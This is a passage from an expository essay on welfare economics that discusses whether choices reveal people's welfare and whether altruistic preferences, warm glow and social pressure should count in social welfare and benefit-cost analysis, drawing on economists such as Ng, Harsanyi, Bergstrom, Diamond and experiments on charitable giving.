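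The same could happen in medicine, where mistakes about someone's welfare are more serious. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor would estimate how far the patient misjudges probabilities and overweights losses, then remove those biases from the answers. If the patient had turned down long treatments in the survey to spare her family from caring for her, the corrected answers would still reflect that motive, so the doctor would know better what she wanted without knowing which treatment was best for her.

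### Norma and the non-comparability problem

Even if everyone chose for their own good, a planner could not always learn from their choices what to do for them, because being given something can feel very different from choosing it. Bernheim and Rangel saw this difficulty. If a planner must give someone a red car or a green one, and she cares only about the colour, he can ask which she would choose. But if she also cares about who does the choosing, he can't give her the option she would have chosen, because choosing a car and being given the same car are different options to her. Bernheim and Rangel leave the chooser's identity out of the description of the options, so that her choices can still guide the planner.

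Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the Non-Comparability Problem. In their example, adapted from Kőszegi and Rabin, Norma divides money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish at heart, and badly wants someone to take the decision away from her and give her all the money.

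Kőszegi and Rabin give a formula for people like this, who suffer a penalty when they fall short of a standard they could have met. In a simple version with invented numbers, there is $10 to divide, Norma's standard is to make the smaller share as large as possible, and each dollar by which she falls short costs her 2 units of wellbeing. If she splits the money, she gets $5 and meets the standard. If she takes everything, her friend gets $0 when he could have had $5. If someone else hands her everything, she had no fairer option to turn down. Her wellbeing is then

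she splits: 5 − 2(5 − 5) = 5

she takes everything: 10 − 2(5 − 0) = 0

someone hands her everything: 10 − 2(0 − 0) = 10

A planner who sees her split the money every time will conclude that he should split it for her. He then gives her 5 when he could have given her 10.

More observations of the same kind would not help him. Let *U*(*X*, *x*) be Norma's wellbeing when she chooses *x* from the menu *X*. If she picks *x*\*, the planner learns that

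*U*(*X*, *x*\*) ≥ *U*(*X*, *x*) for every *x* in *X*.

Now add any amount *W*(*X*) that depends on the menu but not on what she picks from it. It raises or lowers both sides equally, so

*U*(*X*, *x*\*) + *W*(*X*) ≥ *U*(*X*, *x*) + *W*(*X*)

and she makes exactly the same choices. For instance, let *W* be −8 when being handed everything is the only possibility, and 0 otherwise.

| Situation | Wellbeing by *U* | Wellbeing by *U* + *W* |
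|---|---|---|
| Norma splits the money | 5 | 5 |
| Norma takes everything | 0 | 0 |
| Someone hands her everything | 10 | 2 |

Norma behaves the same way in the middle and right-hand columns, although she longs for someone to take over in the first and would hate it in the second. People choose only between options on the same menu, so their choices can't show whether a policy that changes the menu makes them better or worse off.

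Kőszegi and Rabin state the result in its most general form. For any situation a person might face, some account of her wellbeing fits everything she chooses and ranks that situation as the best of all. If a woman always chooses cake over a painful early death, her choices are still consistent with her being happiest if death were her only option. Nobody believes this, but we reject it because of common sense rather than anything she chose.

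Given that Norma has to choose, splitting the money is best for her because she would feel so bad about taking it all, so she is not an example of commitment in Sen's narrow sense. Despite the non-comparability problem, an observer can therefore still infer from her choice what is best for her *among the options on that menu*. Commitment undermines that inference too. In the earlier example, Asha scored the surgery at 4 for her own welfare and 9 for duty, and the holiday at 10 and 0. An observer who sees her pay for the surgery could explain her choice equally well by scoring it at 13 for her own welfare and 0 for duty. More generally, if people choose whatever has the highest total of welfare and duty, any guess about their welfare will fit their choices if the observer adjusts the duty scores to compensate. The same ambiguity affects programs that infer goals from behaviour.

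### Why letting people choose their menus doesn't help

We might seem able to find out whether Norma would rather not make the decision by letting her choose between dividing the money herself and leaving the division to someone who will certainly give her everything. If she would rather not decide, we would expect her to leave it to the other person.

She won't hand over the decision, because she would be knowingly leaving her friend with nothing when she could have secured him $5. She would feel as responsible as if she had taken the money directly, so her wellbeing would again be 0. She keeps the decision and splits the money, and the economist wrongly concludes that she values the chance to share.

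Economists have used choices of this kind to put a dollar value on the experience of choosing. If someone is indifferent between accepting $2 and doing a decision task that will pay her $3, economists infer that having to decide is as bad for her as losing $1. But suppose she also feels guilty about avoiding the task, and the guilt is as bad as losing 50 cents. Opting out is then worth only $1.50 to her, and since she is indifferent, the task must be worth $1.50 too. Having to decide is therefore as bad for her as losing $1.50, so the economists' estimate is a third too low.

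Perhaps such feelings fade as a choice becomes more remote from its result. Someone who picks a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish might agonise over the dish and feel nothing about the cuisine. Bernheim and colleagues allow for this in a more flexible model, in which a person's utility is the value of the item they end up with plus a separate feeling for each stage at which they had a real choice. A planner who assigns items to people needs to know the value of the items without the feelings. Proposition 1 in their paper is that no set of choices can reveal this value, however many stages the economist observes.

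Suppose an economist finds that splitting the money is worth 5 to someone when she chooses it. All 5 might come from the money, or 1 from the money and 4 from pride in having been fair. Whatever value the economist proposes for the money, some value for the pride keeps the total at 5 and leaves every choice unchanged. She would get the value of the money without any feeling about having chosen it only if she had no choice at any stage, and then the economist would have no choice to observe. An earlier stage, at which she chooses whether to have the choice, adds another feeling whose size the economist doesn't know.

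Economists can avoid this problem by assuming that people have no feelings about the earliest stage. They can't test that assumption with choices from the stages they have observed, and Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for it. If picking a dish can be stressful, so can picking a restaurant. In some cases it is hard even to make sense of the assumption. For example, an economist who wants to know how people feel about having no say in a decision could ask them to choose whether to have one, but that choice would itself give them a say.

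Economists can still learn from choices. Kőszegi and Rabin think the extra assumptions economists need are usually mild enough that there is little reason to worry, unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. For example, people probably feel much the same about an apple whether they picked it from two fruits or three. Concern for other people is a reason for doubt. Most experimental subjects would rather have $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have $10 each, which suggests that they don't mind getting less than the stranger. But they might be happier if someone gave them and the stranger $10 each, and still not choose that split themselves because they would feel worse about costing the stranger $15.

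To find out, an economist has to ask people how they feel as well as watch what they do. Bernheim and colleagues do both in an experiment on giving, using people's choices to infer how much weight they put on feelings such as guilt and pride. They assume that people ultimately want a better set of feelings for themselves, an assumption that fits Norma but not Asha.

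## Whether altruistic preferences should count in social welfare

A planner comparing policies has to weigh gains to some people against losses to others. The simplest method, which utilitarians favour, is to assign a number to each person's position and add them up. Economists usually derive those numbers from preferences, and people's preferences are partly about other people. Asha's total ranking put the surgery at 13 and the holiday at 10, but 9 of the 13 points reflected what she owed a stranger. Even a planner who fully knew everyone's preferences would have to decide whether to count those 9 points.

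### Counting Ben twice

Suppose that we can compare welfare between people, and that a planner must choose between policies X and Y. Ben cares only about himself. Ann cares about Ben's welfare exactly as much as her own, so her total utility is the sum of the two.

| Policy | Ann's own welfare | Ben's own welfare | Ann's total utility | Ben's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
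| Y | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

If the planner adds up own welfare, X wins:

X: 10 + 0 = 10

Y: 5 + 4 = 9

If the planner adds up total utilities, Y wins:

X: 10 + 0 = 10

Y: 9 + 4 = 13

The total of 13 is 5 + 4 + 4, because Ben's welfare of 4 is counted once through Ben and again through Ann. Economists call this double counting. Ann ranks X above Y even after giving Ben's welfare full weight, so a planner who picks Y out of respect for her concern for Ben is choosing the policy she likes less.

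One might still favour Y because Ben gets nothing under X. That is an argument for equality, and the planner can give equality some weight without consulting Ann's feelings about Ben. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, has an example that avoids this distraction. One person is self-interested, and the other cares half as much about the first person's welfare as about their own. Their welfare levels are 2 and 7 under one policy, and 6 and 2 under the other. The worse-off person has 2 either way, and the better-off person has 7 instead of 6 under the first policy, so anyone who treats the two people alike should choose it. But their total utilities are

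first policy: 2 + (7 + 1) = 10

second policy: 6 + (2 + 3) = 11

Ng uses the case of parents and children to argue that a person's welfare does not deserve extra weight just because somebody else cares about it. Laws against neglect are meant to ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents' does, but they are not meant to make it count for more, however much most parents love their children.

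Double counting does not always change the ranking. If Ben cared about Ann as much as she cares about him, both would score X at 10 and Y at 9. The totals would be 20 and 18, so X would still rank above Y, as it does when only own welfare counts. The distortion comes from uneven concern. If a hospital ranked patients by adding up everyone's utility, a patient with ten devoted friends would move ahead of an equally sick patient with none.

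### Filtering preferences before adding them

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this unevenness on grounds of equality. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* explains the distinction he drew in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that equal consideration requires the planner to respect personal preferences and ignore external ones. The planner would count my wish to be rich and yours, but not my wish that you be poor, because counting it would give me a say in how much your wish counts.

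The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He first replaced people's actual preferences with fully informed and carefully reasoned ones. Some nasty preferences might survive this, so he also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, our obligations to others rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but Harsanyi excludes the hostile part of their personality when defining social good.

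This filter keeps altruistic preferences, but by 1995 Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, including these. Ng presumes that he wanted to avoid counting anyone more than once.

Harsanyi needed an exclusion like this because he based utility on a person's own wants and preferences, which he held to be the final test of what is good for that person. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he criticised theories that equate utility with happiness because they leave no room for truly altruistic acts. He wrote that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. If utility measures everything that parents want, it includes what they want for their children, so a planner who adds up utilities without filtering out such preferences gives extra weight to children with devoted parents.

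The objection about double counting applies to malice as much as to kindness. Suppose Ann resents Ben and subtracts half of his welfare when she ranks outcomes. She scores Y at 5 − 2 = 3, so the total for Y is 3 + 4 = 7, and Ben's welfare of 4 adds only 2 to the total. A planner who wants everyone to count equally must therefore ignore Ann's feelings about Ben, whether they are warm or hostile.

A planner who excludes malicious preferences but counts kind ones cannot defend her method by saying that she simply counts what people want. She needs a further moral reason, such as Harsanyi's point about goodwill. She could be consistent by counting every preference, and Harsanyi cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart as opposing his exclusion of antisocial preferences. Harsanyi's later view is also consistent, because it ignores everything people want for others.

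### Reasons to count concern for others

The most direct argument for counting altruistic preferences is that they are people's own preferences. If an analyst counts what Jill would pay for wine without asking why she wants it, it seems high-handed to ask why when she offers to pay for other people's vaccinations. This is a good argument if the total is meant to measure what people want, but a weaker one if it is meant to measure how well their lives go. An analyst can leave out Asha's concern for the stranger without thinking it foolish or unworthy, because the total already counts the stranger's recovery at full value.

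That defence works only if the total includes the stranger. Ng says that pure concern for others should be excluded when social welfare already takes full account of those others. Planners often fail to take full account of them. If the stranger lives abroad and the finance ministry counts only residents, ignoring Asha's concern leaves the stranger out of the calculation entirely. The better remedy is to count the stranger directly. When the ministry's rules forbid this, counting the concern of residents like Asha may be a reasonable second best.

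Another argument for counting altruistic preferences is that what happens to others often changes how people feel. Ng imagines that either S or M must die, and that people draw lots to decide which. They are the same age and equally capable, but S has no close friends, while M has many relatives who love her and would suffer badly from her death. Most people would hope that M survives. Her relatives' grief is a loss to them in addition to M's own loss, so counting it is not double counting.

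Dworkin's filter seems to remove this grief, since the relatives' preference is about what happens to M. Ng finds it absurd to disregard a mother's sorrow at her child's death, which could hurt her more than starvation. Dworkin might say that the death also reduces the mother's own opportunities, so her preference is not wholly external. But Ng thinks we can always change the example so that her opportunities stay the same and she still suffers. Other critics doubt that there is a clear line between personal and external preferences.

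### Sympathy in, commitment out

Ng instead counts "minding" effects, where another person's welfare changes how I feel, but excludes "concerning" effects, where it changes only what I choose. Minding is close to what Sen calls sympathy, and concerning is close to what he calls commitment.

Consider a father who turns down a job he would have loved so that he can stay near his daughter. Suppose this costs him 10, that seeing her happy gives him back 6, and that she gains 15. The change in the total is

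−10 + 6 + 15 = 11

The 6 belongs in the total because he feels it. His willingness to bear a net loss of 4 for her sake adds nothing more, because it reflects his concern for her 15, which the planner has already counted.

Ng reports that economists have told him several times that there can be no net loss in such a case, because a father who chooses to stay must be happier staying. He replies with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A sends you to a life worth 1,000 trillion units of happiness and everyone else on earth to hell. Button B sends you to a life worth 999 trillion units and everyone else to a pleasant place. You will remember nothing afterwards, so you cannot feel guilty or proud, and two seconds is too short to feel much. Ng thinks most people would press B, although the example stipulates that A is better for them.

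Like Overvold's case of the father, this is a counterexample to the claim that anyone who chooses to help must benefit from it. Ng himself, however, believes minding is more common than concerning.

Commitment in Sen's sense is wider than concern for other people's welfare, and the reason for leaving it out of the total is correspondingly wider. Asha's 9 stood for doing what she owed. Someone who admits an error that nobody would have noticed may be acting on a similar duty without benefiting anyone, so there is no one for the planner to count twice. The planner should leave such points out because they do not measure anybody's welfare. If the surgery is worth 50 to the stranger, the change in welfare when Asha pays is

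(4 − 10) + 50 = 44

A planner who uses her total ranking instead gets

(13 − 10) + 50 = 53

and records a gain of 3 for Asha, who lost 6.

Ng's rule has the uncomfortable consequence that feelings count whatever their source. A sadist's enjoyment goes into the total, and so does the misery of someone who envies a neighbour's new car. Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences would remove both. Ng would let planners disregard many feelings about other people for practical reasons, such as the bad side effects of rewarding such feelings, but he thinks they still count in principle.

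The rule also relies on Ng's view that welfare is happiness. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe Norman, who pays an extra $100 in tax towards relief for families who have lost their homes in a flood. He would gladly have given the money for this purpose, but he never hears of the flood and assumes the government wasted his $100. A hedonist would say the relief effort made Norman worse off, while a simple preference theory implies that it made him better off, because the world is closer to what he wants. Bernheim and Taubinsky find neither answer fully satisfactory, and prefer a theory in which Norman's own preferences determine how much his awareness matters.

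The simple preference theory also creates a problem for planners, who would have to count the families' recovery once for the families and again for every taxpayer who would have approved of it, including those who never find out. A desire theorist can avoid this by including only what people want for their own sake when adding up welfare, as Barrett proposes. The designer of a machine that serves several people at once would also have to choose which preferences to count.

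### Alice and Bob's apartment

Many economists would rather not compare one person's welfare with another's. In benefit-cost analysis, they add up what everyone would pay for a project and check whether the total exceeds the cost. If people are selfish and the project passes, some way of sharing the cost makes everybody better off.

Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004) shows how altruism can make this test give the wrong answer. Alice (a different Alice from the soup kitchen volunteer) and Bob live together but keep separate budgets. A larger apartment would cost them another $250 a month. It has a study, which Alice would pay $100 a month to use, and a lounge, which Bob would pay $100 a month to use. Each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have their room. The monthly benefits come to $300 if we include these altruistic amounts and $200 if we don't, so the apartment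 passes the test only if we include them.

Suppose they take the apartment and split the extra rent. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100, and so loses $25. If each cares half as much about the other's money as about their own, the change for Alice is

−25 + ½(−25) = −37.50

and it is the same for Bob. Their affection makes the mistake worse. When Alice said she would pay $50 for Bob to have a lounge, she was imagining that he would get it for nothing. An analyst who counts her pleasure in his lounge must also count her regret about his rent, and once both are in, the apartment is worth taking only if the extra rent is below $200.

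Bergstrom generalises this to people who are "purely altruistic", meaning that they care about others' welfare as those others see it. A purely altruistic Alice has no opinion about whether Bob should buy a lounge or shoes. If everyone's altruism is like this, any project whose private values add up to more than its cost can be financed in a way that everyone would welcome.

A project might have everyone's support even if its private benefits add up to less than its cost, for a reason unrelated to its merits. If Alice were rich and Bob poor, both might be glad to see some of her money go to him, and even a slightly wasteful project could please them both by moving money from her to him. Bergstrom therefore starts from a situation in which no transfer of money would suit everyone. From there, under some standard technical assumptions, providing more of a public good (one that is available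 to everyone, such as clean air) can't make everyone better off if people's private values for a little more of it add up to less than the extra amount costs.

### Caring about people and caring about what they get

In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1993) applied this conclusion to environmental valuation, arguing that analysts should measure benefits by the sum of private valuations. According to Bergstrom, several environmental economists who discussed the paper with Milgrom found it hard to accept that altruistic values should be ignored. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that a valuation made from altruism is as legitimate as one made for any other reason.

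Counting sympathy can make a project seem worthwhile even when every way of sharing its cost leaves someone worse off. In a hypothetical case, keeping a wood open costs $300 a year. Ten walkers value it at $20 each, and a hundred neighbours who never go there would each pay $1.50 for the walkers' sake. Private values come to $200, and the neighbours' sympathy raises the total to $350. If the walkers pay $20 each and the neighbours $1 each, the walkers are no better off than they would be without the wood, so the neighbours have paid for nothing. If the walkers pay less, the neighbours must pay more, and the extra always exceeds what the walkers' gain is worth to the neighbours. Milgrom's rule gives the right answer here, and Hanemann's objection does not show how the cost could be shared.

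The result changes if the neighbours care more about the walkers getting fresh air than about how well off the walkers are. Economists call this paternalistic altruism, because the neighbours want the walkers to have a particular good, whatever the walkers themselves would rather have. The neighbours then get what they want even if the walkers pay almost as much as they value the wood. Walkers could pay $18 each and neighbours $1.20 each, which would cover the $300, and everyone would approve. So the benefit-cost calculation should include the neighbours' $1.50, though it still doesn't follow that the neighbours' own lives go better.

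The walkers' own valuations already include everything that altruists who respect others' wishes care about, but they leave out what paternalists, who disregard those wishes, care about. Although it may seem perverse, the calculation therefore takes more account of paternalists than of respectful altruists.

This distinction matters most for the value of safety. Suppose a road improvement cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, saving one life on average. If each of them would pay $40 for their own safety, saving that life is worth $4 million. If each would also pay $10 for everybody else's safety, the value could rise to $5 million. When people are purely altruistic, the transport ministry should use $4 million, because they care about what others pay for the improvement as well as how others benefit from it.

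Michael Jones-Lee, an economist who studied the value of safety, found that Bergstrom's original result also holds for one kind of paternalistic preference. But when people's concern for others is focused mainly on safety, the right figure lies between what people would pay for their own safety and the total that includes everything they would pay for the safety of others. One would expect this if people care more about other drivers' brakes than about those drivers' holidays, but do not want them to spend all their money on brakes.

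The altruistic part may be much larger than in this example. Bergstrom describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much for everyone in the country. The payments were hypothetical, but even if people exaggerated a good deal, how an analyst treats altruism could decide whether a safety programme passes.

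### What people mean when they say they would pay

Analysts can avoid part of the problem by changing the question. If Alice and Bob had been asked what each would pay for the larger apartment, knowing they would split the cost equally, both would have said $100. In less symmetrical cases, Bergstrom suggests asking people what they would pay for only the benefits to themselves. Per-Olov Johansson proposed asking what they would pay if every other person had to pay exactly what the project was worth to that person. Nobody else would then gain from the project, so a pure altruist would have no reason to offer more for their sake.

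Such questions work less well for wild places and animals. Someone might be willing to pay $40 to protect a remote forest they will never visit. Economists call this $40 a passive use value or existence value (Carson 2012, *Contingent Valuation*). If nobody else will visit the forest either, there is no other visitor's enjoyment to count twice, so Milgrom's argument about sympathy does not apply. But the $40 is still only weak evidence of the respondent's own welfare.

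The questions in these surveys can be ambiguous. A typical one asks for the most a household would pay for a programme that increases the number of whooping cranes by a tenth. Bergstrom points out that people might take this to mean either what they would give if the increase depended on them alone, or the largest tax rise they would accept for themselves and others like them. Someone with strong altruistic motives would probably name a much larger sum under the first interpretation, but benefit-cost analysis requires the amount given under the second.

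Stevens, More and Glass went back to people who had said they would pay to restore wildlife and asked them why. About 40% said they wanted to do their "fair share". Others mentioned the pleasure of knowing the animals would continue to exist, or of having contributed to a good cause. On Ng's distinction, a planner adding up welfare should count those pleasures if people really feel them. A wish to do one's fair share looks more like commitment. It may also depend on what other people pay, which a question about one household's contribution leaves out. Stevens and colleagues concluded that analysts will often misinterpret existence values unless they find out people's motives.

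### The giver's pleasure and the tax system

Economists call the pleasure people get from their own giving a "warm glow". Suppose a government spends less on a hospital and subsidises donations instead, so that donors make up the difference. Patients notice no change, but donors now feel a glow they did not feel as taxpayers. Diamond (2006), in *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*, considers whether this glow is a reason to make the switch.

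In his model, people act as if they were maximising

*u*(*c*) − *a* + *v*(*G*) + *w*(*g*)

where *c* is what they consume, *a* is the burden of their job, *G* is the total amount of the public good, and *g* is their own donation. The last term, *w*(*g*), is the warm glow. Diamond works out the best policy for a government that includes *w*(*g*) in social welfare, and then for one that leaves it out.

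Subsidised giving helps both governments tax high earners more. High earners can take an easier job for less money, which limits how heavily a government can tax them. If the better-paid job comes with a subsidy for giving, people who leave it also lose the chance to contribute cheaply to something they value, so they will accept a higher tax to stay.

The two governments differ over whose gifts to subsidise. In a version of the model with one type of high earner and one type of low earner, the government that ignores warm glow subsidises only the high earners. The government that counts warm glow may subsidise both, and under plausible assumptions at nearly the same rate. That government also treats the hospital as costing less than it appears to, because donors enjoy paying for it. Diamond warns against basing policy on the model, which assumes that fundraising costs nothing, although charities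 spend considerable sums on it.

Diamond accepts that there is a clear argument for counting warm glow, because people act on these preferences. But he finds it hard to believe that giving people warm glows is a good use of resources. He points out that people also get satisfaction from voting and from campaigning for public spending. If a planner counts the glow of donors and ignores the glow of campaigners, switching from taxes to donations will look like a gain even if people are no happier overall. Warm glow also depends heavily on context, he argues, and donors to a hospital might lose it if they realised that the government had underfunded the hospital to give them the opportunity to donate. He adds Peter Hammond's argument about altruism, which is that social welfare already includes the hospital's benefit to its patients, so counting the donors' glow as well counts that benefit twice.

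This last argument is less convincing than the others. If the glow is a real feeling, it is part of the donor's own welfare, just as the relatives' grief for M is part of theirs. Bishop (2018) found that economists still disagreed about whether values based on warm glow should count as economic values, and even about how to define warm glow.

Diamond's strongest point is that some of what looks like warm glow may be relief from social pressure. Suppose someone collecting for a hospital comes to a woman's door and makes her feel worse by 5 units, and donating reduces this to 1. A planner who looks only at the effect of giving would count a benefit of 4. But she is still worse off by 1 than if nobody had called, even before we count the money she gave. A policy that sent out more collectors would then produce more of this supposed warm glow while making people feel worse. Funding the hospital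 from taxes might spare them the visit.

If $500 donations come from someone who loves giving, someone who wants the collector to leave and someone like Asha, a model fitted to their tax records will give all three the same *w*(*g*). To tell them apart, economists need evidence of how givers feel, which some have tried to collect in experiments. Without it, a government that includes warm glow in social welfare will count Asha's sense of duty as pleasure.

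## Experiments on giving and the welfare of the giver

A donor who loves giving is glad when a charity's collector visits, while a donor who only wants the collector to leave would pay to have missed the visit. Economists use this difference in opt-out designs, which let people give up money to avoid being asked to share. They treat the amount given up as the welfare loss from being asked.

### Nine dollars to leave quietly

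*What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) builds on the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, divides money with an anonymous receiver, who has to accept the result. They play only once, so the dictator can't hope for anything in return. Dictators still give away 20% to 30% of the money on average, and many economists have taken this as a sign that dictators care how receivers fare.

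Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University, acting as dictators, each decided how to divide $10 with a receiver. Before telling the receivers anything, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 to leave. A receiver whose dictator left would get nothing and would never learn that there had been money to divide. Someone who cares only about who gets how much should refuse this offer, because she can keep all $10 if she is selfish, or keep $9 and give away $1 if she is generous. But 11 of the 40 accepted, and nine of those 11 had just decided to give the receiver something.

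The experimenters then ran the game with 21 new dictators, nine of whom left. Another 24 played a private version, in which receivers got any gift as an unexplained addition to their pay for an earlier task. Only one left. People who wanted to escape a hard decision, or who thought the experimenters expected them to leave, would have left the private game too. Most of those who left therefore seem to have paid to avoid the receiver's bad opinion.

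Dana and colleagues describe such a person with a formula that other economists had used for tipping taxi drivers:

*U* = *X* − *m* − α|μ − *m*|

Here *X* is the dictator's money, *m* is her gift, μ is the gift she thinks the receiver expects, and α is how much she minds departing from that expectation. Suppose she thinks the receiver expects $5, and her α is 2. Her utility is

she keeps everything: 10 − 0 − 2(5 − 0) = 0

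she gives $5: 10 − 5 − 2(5 − 5) = 5

she leaves with $9: 9 − 0 − 2(0 − 0) = 9

If she can't leave, she gives half, and giving half is then the best option for her. But she would have been better off by 4 if she could have taken the $9 and left. Her gift doesn't show that she gained from the chance to give or that she cared about the receiver.

This doesn't describe everyone. Across the two standard games, 43 of the 61 dictators had planned to give. Seventeen of them left, but 26 stayed and gave, as did 13 of the 24 dictators in the private game, where receivers would not know who had given them the money. They may have enjoyed giving, or felt for the receiver. Some may have thought they owed a stranger a share of money they had received by luck. A dictator who thinks this has a reason to refuse the $9, since the receiver gets nothing if she takes it. She may refuse it even if leaving would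 be better for her. An economist who infers her welfare from what she will pay to leave would conclude that the game did her no harm.

In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), Lazear, Malmendier and Weber also let people avoid a dictator game. They concluded that people often share because they don't want to look selfish. Bernheim and colleagues later found the same pattern of choices in a larger sample. Many participants left even when they could have made more money by staying and keeping everything.

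### A flyer on the doorknob

People avoid requests outside the laboratory too. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which a caller who sounded African American phoned white liberals and conservatives. He said he had spent his last dime on a wrong number and asked them to call a tow truck for him. The liberals were more likely to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

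DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, applied the opt-out design to door-to-door fundraising. They left a flyer on some doorknobs beforehand giving the exact time of the collector's visit. People who like to give could make sure they were home, and people who dislike saying no could go out or ignore the bell. Some flyers also had a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick. The experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, lists 3,166 households without a flyer, 3,432 with the plain flyer and 1,070 with the box.

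In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and colleagues report that the flyer cut the share of households opening the door by 10% to 25%. The flyer with the box cut giving by 30%, and most of the lost gifts were under $10. If most people had welcomed the chance to give, the flyer should have led more of them to open the door.

DellaVigna and colleagues combined these results with a second field experiment, in which they asked households to answer surveys, and estimated a model of why people give. In their published estimates, the cost of saying no to a collector is $3.80 for a charity in the household's own state and $1.40 for one elsewhere.

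Diamond worried that some apparent warm glow is only relief from social pressure, and a social pressure cost of $3.80 is large enough for this to matter. A man who gets no pleasure from giving would still give $3 to avoid that cost if $3 satisfied the collector, and he would end up $3 worse off than if nobody had called.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that their campaigns lowered households' welfare on average. This finding could support a do-not-solicit list, but they suggest simply giving households a way to opt out. They expect similar results for phone campaigns and charity banquets, and weaker ones for letters, which are easier to ignore.

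The estimate depends on their division of donors into people who like to give and people who would rather not but dislike refusing. Asha belongs to neither group. If she thought she owed something to the hospital, she would open the door and give, whether or not a flyer had warned her. A model with only those two motives would probably take her for someone who likes to give, and count her gift as a gain. If many donors are like her, the campaigns did more harm to donors than the model implies. (They may still have done more good than harm overall, since the charities gained.)

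### Splitting the money or having a computer split it

Opt-out designs also give misleading results when people feel guilty about opting out, as Norma would, and we can't tell from choices alone how many people resemble her. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they recorded participants' feelings as well as their choices. They recruited participants in 2021 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and their main analysis covers 2,365 people.

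Each participant chose seven times how to divide money with a partner. In the first division, she could take $2 and leave her partner 50 cents, or take $4 and leave nothing. Over the next three, the amount the more equal option left her partner rose to $2. Over the last three, the amount she could keep by leaving nothing fell from $4 to $2.50. The share of participants choosing the more equal option rose from 32% in the first division to 83% in the last. Participants also saw a computer assign each of these allocations, and they knew their partners would not hold them responsible for those allocations.

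After each outcome, participants rated seven feelings from 1 to 5: guilt, pride, satisfaction with the money, a sense of fairness, a sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. They also rated how they would have felt about the option they had turned down.

It would have been simpler to use only the happiness ratings. Bernheim and colleagues object that words like "happy" already tell people how to weigh their feelings. Suppose Norman scores 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness, with higher scores meaning that he feels better. If he associates happiness with being well fed, he may count hunger twice:

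(3 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 4

If he associates satisfaction with having energy, he may count tiredness twice when someone asks how satisfied he is:

(3 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 5

Neither answer shows how much he actually cares about food compared with rest.

The experimenters took the weights from people's choices instead, building on earlier work by Benjamin and colleagues. They gave each option a score,

*v* = β₁ × guilt + β₂ × pride + … + β₇ × overall satisfaction

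and looked for the weights β that best predicted which options people chose. Moving an option's overall satisfaction from the lowest rating to the highest, with the other feelings held fixed, made people 39 percentage points more likely to choose it. The same change in happiness made them 31 points more likely to choose it, and the same change in guilt made them 13 points less likely. Pride made almost no difference once the model included the other feelings.

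The weights estimated from the opt-out games also predicted choices in the ordinary divisions fairly well. The results were much the same when a separate group of about 200 people rated their feelings before choosing, so participants were probably not adjusting their ratings to justify their choices.

### Turning feelings into dollars

A score of this kind has no natural unit, so the experimenters converted it into what economists call money-metric utility. This is the amount of money that would leave a person exactly as well off as the outcome in question. They used a simple benchmark, in which the computer gives the participant some money, gives her partner nothing and mentions no alternative. If *v*₀ is the score for receiving $0 in this way, and each further dollar adds *k* to the score, then an outcome with score *v* is worth

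(*v* − *v*₀) / *k*

dollars. With invented numbers, suppose that receiving $0 scores 1, that each dollar adds 0.5, and that a participant's feelings about keeping $4 for herself score 2.34. Keeping the $4 is then worth

(2.34 − 1) / 0.5 = $2.68

to her, because she would feel just as good if the computer had handed her $2.68.

The experiment's average for keeping $4 was $2.68 when the partner could have had 50 cents, and $2.31 when the partner could have had $2. Participants had the same $4 in both cases, but they seem to have felt worse about keeping it when their partner lost more.

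Participants were better off when the computer made the choice. Bernheim and colleagues compared the same allocation when the participant chose it and when the computer did. Less equal allocations were worth $1.03 more on average when the computer chose them, and more equal ones were worth $0.37 more. Guilt about being selfish would explain the first result. The second is more surprising, since people were prouder of an equal split when they had chosen it. In an earlier draft, Bernheim and colleagues explain that participants still expected to be happier and more satisfied when the computer chose the equal split.

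These differences matter to a planner who wants to know whether to impose equal splits. Going by people's choices, he would compare how well off they are when they choose each option. On average, this overstates by $0.80 how much better the more equal allocation is for them when someone else assigns it. (The $0.80 isn't the gap between $1.03 and $0.37, because it covers all participants and both options, while those figures cover only the options people actually chose.)

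The mistake does not always reverse the answer. When participants could choose between $2 each and $4 for themselves, the equal split was worth $4.34 to them on average and keeping the $4 was worth $2.31. The planner would put the benefit of the equal split at

4.34 − 2.31 = $2.03

and if we subtract about 80 cents, the average participant is still better off with the equal split, even when somebody else imposes it. On this measure, then, the typical participant did not secretly want all the money, as Norma does. But some did. Depending on the division, the planner would overstate the number of people who are better off with the more equal option by between 7% and a little more than 15%. If the true number were 60 in every 100, he would report somewhere between 64 and about 69.

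### Knowing what the computer turned down

In the comparisons so far, participants did not see what else the computer could have chosen. Governments can rarely hide the alternative, because taxpayers usually know that a policy has cost them money. A quarter of the participants in the main analysis therefore saw the rejected option as well.

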